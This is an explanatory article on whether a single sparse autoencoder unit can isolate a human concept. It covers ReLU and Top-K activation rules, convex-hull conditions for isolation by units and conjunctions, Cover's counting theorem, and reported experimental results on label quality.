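# Can a single sparse autoencoder unit isolate a complex concept?

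## Sparse autoencoders and the hope of one concept per unit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It turns each snapshot of that activity into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the snapshot from the list. Each position in the list is a unit. When researchers inspect the units one at a time, many seem to stand for something a person could name, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. If every unit stood for exactly one concept, anyone could tell from the list what the larger network was representing at that moment. Whether a single unit can isolate a complex concept depends on how an SAE computes and on what its training rewards.

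### Activations, directions and polysemantic neurons

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation vector. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the view that most SAE work starts from. In this view, a feature, meaning some property of the input, corresponds to a direction in the space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The standard illustration uses word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

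These directions often do not line up with the coordinate axes, so a single neuron (one entry of the vector) often does not track a single feature. A neuron is polysemantic when it is active on several concepts that people regard as unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

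The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference if each feature is rare, because few features are then present at once. One of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had five features to represent in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when features were common, and represented more when they were rare. The explanation has critics, including Cammarata, whose *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* traces the early polysemantic examples to other causes.

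### From an activation vector to a list of units

An SAE is meant to undo superposition by giving the features more dimensions. The activation vector x has n entries, and the SAE has d units, usually many more than n. It works in three steps.

Each unit first computes a score by multiplying every entry of x by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant, the bias. For all units together this is z = Wx + b, where row i of the matrix W holds the weights of unit i. The score is high when x points in roughly the direction of the unit's weights, and the bias sets how far x must go in that direction before the score turns positive. Many SAEs also subtract a fixed centring vector from x beforehand. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, revised version) points out that this step only changes the value of b.

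An activation rule then converts the scores z into activations a, most of which should be zero. Finally, the SAE multiplies each unit's direction by that unit's activation and adds up the results, plus another constant, to get the reconstruction x̂ (read "x-hat"). Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions so that x̂ comes close to x.

The older activation rule is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive scores alone and replaces the rest with zero: aᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0). This does not by itself keep the number of active units small, so the training loss includes a penalty:

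loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks.

The main alternative, Top-K, keeps the K highest scores, applies ReLU to them and sets every other activation to zero. Because this limits how many units can be active, the loss needs only the reconstruction error. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K SAEs with up to 16 million units on activations from GPT-4.

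A small invented example shows the difference. Let x = (2, 1), and let the SAE have four units. Unit 3 has weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias −1.7, so its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1.7 = 0.3. Suppose the other three units score 1.6, 0.9 and −0.7, K is 2, and the constant in the reconstruction is zero.

| Unit | Direction it adds | Score | Activation under ReLU | Activation under Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
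| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU SAE rebuilds x as 1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.78, 1.14). Its squared error is 0.22² + 0.14² = 0.068. The activations sum to 2.8, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.28 and the loss is 0.348. The Top-K SAE rebuilds x as (1.6, 0.9), and its loss is the squared error alone, 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17.

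Unit 3 has the same positive score in both columns, but under Top-K it is off because two other units scored higher. Suppose that on another input unit 3 still scores 0.3 but unit 2 scores only 0.1, with unit 1 still highest and unit 4 no higher than unit 2. Unit 3's output stays the same under ReLU, but under Top-K the unit turns on even though its own score hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore call ReLU an absolute rule and Top-K a relative one, and the difference matters a good deal for what a single unit can pick out.

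The L1 penalty also shrinks activations, which is one reason Gao and colleagues give for dropping it. Suppose a single unit had to reconstruct the number 2 on its own, with λ = 0.1. Training would minimise (2 − a)² + 0.1a, which is lowest at a = 1.95, so the reconstruction falls short even though the unit could output exactly 2.

Both kinds of rule are in current use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares open SAE collections and reports that Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use Top-K, while Gemma Scope and its successor use JumpReLU, a version of ReLU in which each unit has a learned threshold that its score must exceed. Raising a unit's threshold has the same effect on whether the unit is on or off as lowering its bias, so JumpReLU is also an absolute rule.

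L0, the average number of units active on an input, measures an SAE's sparsity. Under Top-K the researcher sets it more or less directly by choosing K, while under ReLU it depends on λ, which has to be tuned by trial and error. The expansion factor measures the SAE's size relative to its input. It is the number of units divided by the dimension of the input, d/n, which is 4/2 = 2 in the example above. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with expansion factors from 1 to 256 on a layer with 512 neurons. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes SAEs for the language model Qwen3-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. These SAEs have about 64,000 units, an expansion factor of 16, and a K of either 50 or 100. At K = 50, fewer than one unit in a thousand is active on any input.

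### What the training rewards

Neither loss measures whether a unit matches a human concept. The SAE trains only on activation vectors, without labels showing which came from Arabic text and which from computer code. Researchers can therefore hope that a unit will match a concept, but they have to test whether it does.

The argument for this hope assumes that every activation vector is the sum of a few feature directions drawn from a large stock. If so, an accurate description that uses as few directions as possible should use those same directions, and training for accuracy and sparsity should push the units towards the network's own features. But other solutions can also be both accurate and sparse. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme one: an SAE with unlimited units and K = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with units, one for each tiny patch. It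 would be as sparse as possible, but nothing in it would be worth interpreting.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this worry applies to realistic SAEs, using data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Top-K recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, Top-K found 99.9% of them and the other three types found almost none.

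Random directions are a crude stand-in for a language model's activations, and real activations could be easier or harder to decompose. But this data was built to satisfy the argument's premise, and good reconstruction still did not guarantee the right directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, accordingly treats the recovery of a specified structure as an outcome that researchers have to measure separately.

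Even if an SAE found every feature that a network uses, it might contain no unit for "legal language" or "four-star review", because the network's features may not match the categories people have words for.

### How units get their labels

Since training supplies no labels, researchers add them afterwards. They run a large body of text through the model, record how strongly a unit responds at each point, and look for what the passages with the highest activations have in common. At first people did this by hand. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in the older model GPT-2. Bricken and colleagues used Claude in much the same way for SAE units, first to describe a unit and then to predict its activations on new text from that description. For image models, *Language Models Can Explain Visual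 Features via Steering* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which researchers show the images that most activate a unit to a model that handles both pictures and text, and ask it for an explanation.

Top examples show only a unit's strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one examines their weaker activations, so they sampled evenly across the whole range. Their unit for Arabic script shows how much this can matter. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) are Arabic script. When it is barely active, the figure is 25%, and across all its active tokens it is 81%. Someone who read only the strongest examples would see almost nothing but Arabic script, although about a fifth of the tokens that activate the unit are something else.

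What a neuron seems to represent also depends on the choice of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 paper on an early language model, reports that one neuron's top sentences in one dataset clearly pointed to song titles, but its top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs.

Top examples also include only cases in which the unit was active, so they cannot show where it failed to activate. The Arabic unit, for example, misses several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, on which a different unit is active. To find out how common such gaps are, Tian, Tian and Hu had a language model write new passages resembling a unit's activating examples and checked whether the unit was active on them (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). Of 1,347 units with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were active on half of the new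 passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found most of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, so the misses were mostly failures of the units, not flaws in the new passages. The 6% figure is encouraging, but it excludes rare units and units that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. It also doesn't count units with milder gaps, such as those that miss one instance in four.

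Automated scores can miss both kinds of error because they often compare a unit's active passages with random ones, which are seldom similar enough to reveal the error. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) examines a unit, from a close relative of the SAE, that had perfect scores and was easily labelled as responding to search words. But the same passages contained other search words that did not activate the unit. Gao and colleagues cite a case from the earlier work on neurons, where the explanation "stop" scored well for a neuron that was active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real language model while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random starting values. The automated interpretability score was 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything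 specific in training.

A stricter test is whether a unit is active on all the inputs that its label describes and on no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied this test to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. Those were ordinary neurons, which SAE units are supposed to improve on, but the same test applies to SAE units. Zhang and colleagues define it in terms of sets, so that a unit isolates a concept when the set of inputs in the data that activate it is the same as the set to which a human label applies.

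## When a single ReLU unit can isolate a concept

A ReLU unit activates for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so whether it can isolate a concept depends on where the data points lie.

### One side of a flat boundary

A ReLU unit is active when its score is above zero, and the points where the score is exactly zero form its boundary. The boundary is a straight line if the activation vector has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions, if it has more. Every point on the positive side activates the unit, however far it is from the boundary. The unit's activation region, meaning all the inputs on which it is active, is therefore a half-space, the term for one side of a hyperplane.

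Unit 3 in the earlier example had weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias −1.7, which make its boundary the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1.7. This line passes through (1.5, 1) and (2.5, 0.25). The input (2, 1) lies just beyond it, so its score was only 0.3. Changing the weights turns the line and changing the bias slides it, but it always stays straight.

A JumpReLU unit is also active on a half-space, because its threshold only shifts the boundary. The same is true of any unit that a researcher counts as active only above some level, such as the Arabic unit with its cut-off of 5. In a Top-K SAE, a unit is active only when its activation is among the K largest, so it is active on only part of the half-space.

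The score at any point on the segment between two inputs is a weighted average of their scores. A unit is therefore active on the whole segment if it is active on both inputs, and silent on the whole segment if it is silent on both. A region is convex if it contains the entire segment between any two of its points. The regions where a ReLU unit is active and silent are thus both convex, which determines what the unit can isolate.

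### The condition for one unit

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A unit that is active on a whole concept and inactive on all other data must also be active throughout the concept's hull and inactive throughout the hull of the other data. This is impossible if the two hulls share a point.

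Zhang and colleagues prove that nothing else stands in the way. Write C for the concept, N for the rest of the data and Conv for the convex hull. By Theorem 4.2 of their revised version, one unit can isolate C exactly when

Conv(C) and the closure of Conv(N) have no point in common.

The closure of a region is the region plus its edge. The edge matters only when other data come arbitrarily close to the concept. Suppose the concept is every number from 1 to 2, and the other data are all the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. The hulls don't overlap, but because a unit's score changes gradually, a unit with a positive score at 1 also has one just below 1. In a finite dataset, other data cannot come arbitrarily close to the concept, since there is always some gap between two different points.

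The theorem assumes that there are finitely many concepts, that every data point belongs to at least one of them, and that each concept is compact, meaning bounded and including its edge. These conditions are mild, because any finite set of points is compact. The more important assumption is that the unit can have any weights and any bias.

The argument above shows that if a unit isolates the concept, the hulls cannot meet. For the converse, suppose that the hulls are apart. Then there is a closest pair of points, u in the concept's hull and v in the closed hull of the other data, at some distance δ > 0. Let the unit's weights be u − v, and choose the bias so that the boundary perpendicularly bisects the segment from v to u. No point of the concept's hull can lie nearer to the boundary than u. If one did, moving slightly from u towards it would give a point of the hull closer to v, contradicting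 the choice of u. The same reasoning applies to v. The score is therefore at least δ²/2 on the whole concept and at most −δ²/2 on everything else.

### Three groups on a line

The condition can fail for very simple data. Suppose a model represented restaurant reviews by a single number, with bad reviews spread over the interval [0, 1], mixed reviews over [2, 3] and good reviews over [4, 5]. The convex hull of the bad and good reviews is the whole interval [0, 5], which contains every mixed review, so no single unit can isolate the concept "mixed review".

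When inputs lie on a line, a unit's boundary is a point, and the unit is active either on everything above that point or on everything below it. A unit with score x − 1.5 detects the concept of a mixed review, meaning that it is active on every mixed review, but it doesn't isolate the concept because it is also active on every good review.

F1 is a common measure of how close a unit comes. It combines precision, the share of the unit's active inputs that belong to the concept, with recall, the share of the concept on which the unit is active:

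F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A unit's F1 equals 1 only if the unit isolates the concept. The unit x − 1.5 has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. No other unit does better, because a unit that is active on a share s of the mixed reviews must also be active on all the good reviews or all the bad ones, so its F1 is at most 2s/(s + 2). This bound is highest at s = 1, where it equals 2/3.

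Counting errors would be less useful here because it gives the unit x − 1.5 the same score as a unit that is never active. The unit x − 1.5 is wrong on the good reviews, which are one third of the data. A unit that is never active is wrong on the mixed reviews, also one third, but its recall and F1 are both zero. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in their first version, when they used raw error to choose units for small concepts, and they recommend measures such as F1 that take the concept's size into account.

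A single unit can separate the mixed reviews from either the bad reviews or the good reviews alone. For mixed and bad reviews, the closest points are 2 and 1, so the recipe from the proof gives a weight of 1, a boundary at 1.5 and a score of x − 1.5. For mixed and good reviews, it gives a score of 3.5 − x. A researcher who compared the concept with one alternative at a time would find a perfect unit each time, although no single unit separates it from both.

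The two units succeed together, however:

| | Bad reviews, [0, 1] | Mixed reviews, [2, 3] | Good reviews, [4, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of x − 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Activation of 3.5 − x | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 |
| Both active? | no | yes | no |

Labels based on top examples could miss this. The strongest activations of x − 1.5 all come from good reviews, and those of 3.5 − x all come from bad ones. Someone labelling the units from those examples would probably call them "praise" and "complaint". Neither label mentions mixed reviews, which are the only reviews that activate both units.

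The size of the activation carries information that an on-or-off reading discards. When x − 1.5 is active but below 2, the review is always mixed, so a reader could identify mixed reviews from this unit alone by using an upper limit as well as a lower one. But the upper limit adds the second boundary by hand, because an activation below 2 means that x is below 3.5, which is exactly when the other unit is active.

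### Several units together

A conjunction is a set of units that counts as active only when all of them are active. Its activation region is the overlap of their half-spaces. It can be a strip, a triangle or a many-sided solid, but it is always convex, because the line segment between any two of its points lies within every half-space and so within the overlap.

For conjunctions, Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker condition, Theorem 4.4 of the revised version. Some finite conjunction can isolate C exactly when

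Conv(C) and the closure of N have no point in common.

The hull of the other data no longer matters, so other data may lie on every side of the concept, as long as none lie inside the concept's hull or come arbitrarily close to it. The proof builds on the single-unit case. For each point y outside the concept, some unit is active on the whole concept and inactive at y and in a small neighbourhood around it. Because the other data are bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover them, and the conjunction of the corresponding units excludes all the other data. Conversely, a conjunction that is active on the whole concept is active throughout the concept's hull, so any other data there would activate it too.

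The first version's formal definition of isolation by several units requires the units outside the conjunction to be inactive on data outside the concept. Its proofs instead require only that, for each point outside the concept, at least one unit in the conjunction is inactive.

The theorem guarantees that a finite number of units is enough, but that number can be large. Suppose the concept fills a disc of radius 1 in the plane and the other data form a ring around it. If the ring starts at radius 2, four units are enough, with boundaries that form a square around the disc. Three are not enough, because any triangle around the disc has a corner that reaches the ring. If the ring starts at radius 1.1, the conjunction needs eight units, and at 1.01 it needs 23. Each of these units must be active on every point of the concept, so a large conjunction takes up many of the few units that an SAE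 normally activates on an input.

A unit can belong to more than one conjunction, which reduces the number of units needed. Zhang and colleagues show in their first version that m concepts need at most m(m − 1) units if one unit is enough to separate any concept from any other, as in the line example. The limit is six for the three groups of reviews, but four units are enough: 1.5 − x isolates the bad reviews, x − 3.5 isolates the good ones, and the pair x − 1.5 and 3.5 − x isolates the mixed ones.

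Conjunctions also fail on simple data. With the same three groups of reviews, the concept "strong opinion" would consist of the bad and the good ones. Its hull, [0, 5], contains every mixed review. Any unit that is active at both ends of the line is active in the middle, so no conjunction of such units excludes the mixed reviews. The best F1 for any unit or conjunction is 0.8, and a unit that is active on every review reaches it, with a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. The unit x − 3.5 is much more informative, since it is active only on good reviews, but its F1 is only 2/3 because it misses the bad ones. A unit can therefore have a high F1 for a common concept without distinguishing it from anything else.

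Combining the units with "or" would solve this case, because "strong opinion" applies exactly when either 1.5 − x or x − 3.5 is active. An "or" rule can describe a concept made of separate pieces, but it is a different reading of the SAE from the one in the theorem, and it requires a person to know which pieces belong together.

### Concepts inside other concepts

Many human concepts contain others, as "animal" contains "mammal". A unit for "mammal" has to exclude birds and fish as well as chairs and cars, and a network may well place birds and fish closer to the mammals than chairs and cars. One unit can isolate "mammal" only if the convex hull of the mammals does not intersect the convex hull of everything else. A conjunction of units can isolate it only if the hull of the mammals contains no other animals and none come arbitrarily close to it.

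Exact isolation is impossible if the narrower concept shades gradually into the rest of the broader one. Suppose the broader concept covers every point from 0 to 5 and the narrower one covers [2, 3]. There are data just below 2 and just above 3, so any conjunction active on all of [2, 3] is also active slightly outside it. If the data are spread evenly, a conjunction active from 1.99 to 3.01 has an F1 of 0.99, while a single unit has an F1 of at most 0.5 because it is also active on everything to one side of the narrower concept.

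Conjunctions can represent nested concepts naturally, because adding a unit can only shrink the region. In the review example, x − 1.5 alone isolates the broader concept "not a bad review", and adding 3.5 − x narrows it to "mixed review". But this requires the broad unit to stay active on all the narrow cases, so those inputs activate at least two units where one might have been enough for reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues point out that training for sparsity works against this. It can lead to absorption, in which the unit for the general concept stays inactive on some instances of that concept because other units represent them.

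### How many concepts the units could represent

If each concept has to have its own unit, an SAE can represent at most as many concepts as it has units. Conjunctions raise this limit considerably. Let d be the number of units and k the largest number allowed in a conjunction. If different concepts must have different sets of units, the number of concepts is at most the number of non-empty sets with up to k members:

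number of concepts ≤ (d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose k)

This is Theorem 4.8 of the revised version. With 4,096 units, there are 4,096 sets of one unit but about 8.4 million sets of one or two. Allowing sets of three adds about 11.4 billion more. The same formula gives the smallest SAE that could represent a given number of concepts. Representing a million concepts takes a million units if each concept has its own, but only 1,414 if pairs are also allowed, and 182 if triples are allowed too. When k is much smaller than d, the minimum is roughly (k! × number of concepts)^(1/k).

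The bound counts possible names for concepts, and a name need not match anything in the data. An SAE with 4,096 units whose input is the single number in the review example still has no unit or conjunction for "strong opinion". On a line, the region of any conjunction is an interval, a half-line or the empty set, so one or two of its units determine it, and the 11.4 billion triples add no new regions. In a real SAE, many sets of units may never be active together on any input, and different sets may be active on the same inputs. Counting can therefore rule out a small SAE for a large set of concepts, but it cannot show that a large SAE is adequate.

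### Matching a concept outside the data

Isolation concerns only the observed data. The unit x − 3.5 isolates the good reviews, but it is also active at x = 100, where there are no reviews and the concept may not apply. Approximation is stricter because it also requires the activation region to match the concept in the empty space around the data. A single half-space approximates a bounded concept poorly because it extends without limit.

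Conjunctions can approximate a concept to any desired accuracy if and only if the concept is convex, ignoring differences of zero volume (Theorem 4.6 of the revised version). A conjunction is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex, so it cannot curve inward or leave a gap in the middle.

Proposition 4.7 gives a bound on the error. For a concept with a smooth enough edge in r dimensions, some conjunction of m units has an error of at most

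e + A × m^(−2/(r − 1))

where e is the part of the error that comes from the concept not being convex and A is a constant that depends on the concept's shape. More units shrink only the second term, and in high dimensions they shrink it slowly. To halve that term, a conjunction needs about 2.8 times as many units in 4 dimensions, 11 times as many in 8 dimensions and 181 times as many in 16. Zhang and colleagues checked the rate in these three settings by constructing the half-spaces directly, with up to 1,024 of them and no SAE involved. The error fell at about the predicted rate, and sometimes faster. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, so the bound is of little practical help for a concept that fills all of them. It could still matter for concepts that vary in only a few directions.

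### Why high dimensions make isolation easier

Activation vectors have thousands of entries, and the extra dimensions can let a single unit isolate a concept that it could not isolate on a line. Suppose the model represented each review by two numbers, x and x², so that the three groups lay along a curve. A unit with weights (5, −1) and bias −5.25 would have the score 5x − x² − 5.25, which is positive when x is between 1.5 and 3.5 and negative on both the bad and the good reviews, so the unit isolates the mixed reviews. Reversing the signs of its weights and bias gives a unit that isolates "strong opinion", which no conjunction could isolate on the straight line.

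In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often this kind of separation is possible. Take p points in n dimensions with no special alignment, such as three points of a plane on one line. There are 2^p ways to label each point as inside or outside a concept. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

2 × [(p − 1 choose 0) + (p − 1 choose 1) + … + (p − 1 choose n)]

For three points on a line, this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. The two missing labellings are the one that picks out only the middle point, as "mixed review" does, and the one that picks out only the two outer points, as "strong opinion" does.

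With n + 1 points or fewer, every labelling is possible, and with 2(n + 1) points, exactly half are. Given up to 4,097 such points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, like that of Qwen3-8B's activation vectors, some unit could isolate any subset of them, even one chosen at random. The share of labellings that are possible falls sharply around 2(n + 1) points. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives an approximation that puts this share at about 98% for 8,000 points and about 1% for 8,400.

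This weakens a claim Zhang and colleagues made in the first version of the paper. They wrote that concepts in a language model's activation space can be twisted and that their hulls are unlikely to be disjoint, which would make isolation by one unit rare. That version tested only two-dimensional synthetic data, where hulls overlap much more readily than in thousands of dimensions.

A language model produces one activation vector per token at each layer, so a dozen or so pages of text already yield more than 8,400 points, and researchers usually study far more text than that. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary can produce almost none of the possible labellings at that scale. But a human concept can remain separable when most labellings are not, because it groups similar inputs, which a network may well place close together. The activations may also vary in far fewer directions than they have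 entries, which would make separation harder. If all the reviews lay on a straight line through a 4,096-dimensional space, no unit could isolate the mixed ones, because the hulls would lie on that line as well.

With fewer than about 4,000 examples in such a space, a flat boundary can usually fit even meaningless labels perfectly. A perfect fit on a sample that small is therefore weak evidence that a unit could isolate the concept on more data.

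### A unit that could exist and a unit that training finds

Even when the hulls do not intersect, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. A trained SAE has a fixed set of units, which may not include one with those weights. With the right weights, a single unit could produce any of the 2^4,097 possible labellings of the 4,097 points above. The individual units of a 64,000-unit SAE can produce at most 64,000 of these labellings, so the SAE has no unit for nearly all the subsets that a single unit could isolate.

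SAE training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so a boundary that perfectly separates two human categories has no advantage unless it also improves one of those. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their results. In the first version of their paper, they suggest that a larger SAE is more likely to contain a suitable unit because it has more candidates. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a suitable unit for any particular concept.

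In the revised version's test on partly overlapping synthetic clusters, boundaries constructed around the concepts had an error of 0.0142, while the best conjunctions from trained ReLU SAEs had an error of 0.0235. Adding units beyond the first three or four brought little improvement. Better boundaries existed in the same space, but the researchers could not assemble them from the trained units with their selection method.

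The other comparison used Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with activations from the image model DINOv3. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear support vector machine, which uses labelled examples to find a flat boundary between two groups. A single ReLU unit could have any such boundary. The fitted boundaries reached an F1 of about 0.998, so a nearly perfect unit for each class was possible for these images. The best combination of units they evaluated from trained ReLU SAEs reached 0.752.

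The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favored the support vector machine, which used the labels to place its boundaries. The SAEs trained without labels, and the researchers used them only afterwards to choose among the finished units. They also measured the 0.998 on the same images they had used for fitting, so it may overstate how well those boundaries would work on new photographs. It is still the right measurement for testing whether a suitable unit could exist on the given data. It shows that most of the shortfall on Imagenette came from the units that training produced and the way the researchers combined them, rather than from the shape of the classes.

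## When a single Top-K unit can isolate a concept

A Top-K unit is active on an input only if its score is positive and fewer than K other units outrank it. Its activation region therefore depends on the weights and biases of every unit in the SAE and can take shapes that are impossible for a ReLU unit. Zhang and colleagues break ties with a fixed ordering of the units, which affects only the boundaries of these regions.

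### One active unit at a time

The simplest case is K = 1, where only the highest-scoring unit can be active. In the restaurant review example, bad reviews lie in [0, 1], mixed ones in [2, 3] and good ones in [4, 5]. The SAE has three units. Unit A scores 1 on every input, unit B scores x − 2.5 and unit C scores 2.5 − x.

| Review | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Active unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
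| x = 0.5 (bad) | 1 | −2 | 2 | C |
| x = 2 (mixed) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| x = 3 (mixed) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A |
| x = 4.5 (good) | 1 | 2 | −2 | B |

B outranks A when x is above 3.5, and C outranks A when x is below 1.5. Unit A is therefore active when x is between 1.5 and 3.5, so it isolates the mixed reviews, which no single ReLU unit can do. B isolates the good reviews and C the bad ones.

This works because unit A is active when its score is higher than both B's and C's. A's score minus B's is 3.5 − x, so B sets the upper boundary at 3.5. A's score minus C's is x − 1.5, so C sets the lower boundary at 1.5. These two differences are the scores of the two ReLU units whose conjunction isolated the mixed reviews.

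The same construction works for any conjunction when K = 1. If ReLU units with scores s₁, …, sₘ jointly isolate a concept, unit A can isolate it alone by having the constant score 1 and competing with m units whose scores are 1 − s₁, …, 1 − sₘ. Unit A outranks a competitor exactly when the corresponding ReLU score is positive, so A is active exactly where all the ReLU units are. Conversely, a unit's region when K = 1 is always an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. For a finite dataset, a single unit can therefore isolate a concept exactly when the concept's convex hull contains no other data, which is also the condition for ReLU conjunctions.

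However, competition between units makes overlapping concepts harder to isolate. With K = 1, no SAE can have one unit that isolates "mixed review" and another that isolates "not a bad review", because both would have to be active on every mixed review. In general, if several concepts each have their own isolating unit, at most K of them can apply to the same input. The same limit applies to conjunctions, since more than K units can never be active together.

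### Regions in several pieces

When K is 2 or more, the region where a unit is active can also have gaps. Zhang and colleagues give an example with K = 2 and scores of 1 for unit A, x + 2 for unit B and 2 − x for unit C. At x = 0 the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so B and C are active and A is not. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, and at x = −2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so A is active at both points. A is inactive only between −1 and 1, where B and C both score higher.

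For any given set of units, the inputs on which exactly those units outrank A form a convex piece, because each comparison between two scores has a flat boundary. A's full region is the union of these pieces over every set of up to K − 1 units. In the example, the piece where only C outranks A lies below −1, and the piece where only B does lies above 1. With 4,096 units and K = 3, each unit has about 8.4 million such sets, although many of the pieces may be empty or join others.

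Shifting the example by 2.5 along the line gives the scores 1, x − 0.5 and 4.5 − x. Unit A is then silent between 1.5 and 3.5 and active on all the bad and good reviews. It isolates "strong opinion", which no single ReLU unit or conjunction of ReLU units can do.

A larger K allows more gaps. On a line, unit A can have m gaps if K = m + 1 and each gap has two competitors, one that outranks A everywhere above the start of the gap and one that outranks A everywhere below its end. Exactly m competitors then outrank A outside the gaps, so it is active there, but m + 1 outrank it inside a gap, so it is inactive. Any finite set of distinct points can also be projected onto a line so that no two points overlap. So if we can choose K and the competitors freely, some Top-K unit can isolate any subset of a finite dataset.

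This makes the existence of a suitable Top-K unit much less informative than that of a suitable ReLU unit. For a random half of 4,000 points, the construction would need a K of about 1,000, far above the 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope, and nearly all the competing units would exist only to shape one region. In a trained SAE, K is fixed and the competing units must also help reconstruct the data. Zhang and colleagues restrict their geometric theorems to ReLU SAEs because Top-K regions need not be convex.

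### What competition adds and removes

Zhang and colleagues use the term rank interference for when a unit loses activations to higher-ranked units. They measure its effect by comparing the region where a unit is active with the region where it would be active if only its own score mattered. Let P be the set of inputs on which the unit's score is positive, Q the set on which it is active, and I the set of inputs in P but not in Q. On every input in I, at least K other units outrank the unit.

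Let C be the concept, and let the error of a region be the share of the data that it wrongly includes or misses. Then

error(Q) = error(P) + share of data in both C and I − share of data in I but outside C.

The formula follows because removing I from P changes the status of only the inputs in I. Inputs in I that belong to the concept go from true positives to misses, which adds to the error. The rest of I were false positives, so removing them reduces the error.

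A variant of the K = 1 example shows both effects. Suppose A's score is still 1 and C's is still 2.5 − x, but B's is now x − 1.5, so B outranks A whenever x is above 2.5. Suppose also that the three groups are equally large and evenly spread. A's score is positive on every review, so for the concept "mixed review" the error of P is 2/3. Competition removes all the bad and good reviews, which reduces the error by 2/3, but it also removes the upper half of the mixed ones, which adds 1/6 and leaves an error of 1/6. For the concept "strong opinion", the same competition raises the error from 1/3 to 5/6, because it removes every true positive and only half of the false positives.

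Competition therefore helps with a concept when it removes more false positives than true positives. The formula also guarantees that the error of a Top-K unit exceeds that of a ReLU unit with the same score by at most the share of true positives lost. It doesn't apply to comparisons between separately trained Top-K and ReLU SAEs, because their scores would differ.

### Reading a Top-K unit on its own

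In the original K = 1 example, a researcher who inspected the inputs that activate unit A would correctly label it "mixed review". But A has the same score on every input, so its weights contain no information about reviews. The weights of B and C distinguish mixed reviews from the rest. Deleting B would make A active on every good review as well. Keeping all three units but raising K to 2 would make A active on every review, because B and C never both outrank it.

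Trained units are unlikely to have constant scores, but the regions where they are active depend on other units' scores in the same way. A label for a Top-K unit therefore applies to the unit within a particular SAE at a particular K. It may not hold for the unit's direction alone, or after someone edits other units. In tests on images and sentences, Zhang and colleagues often found that a single Top-K unit matched a concept best. They caution that such a match need not mean the underlying computation is simple or independent of other units.

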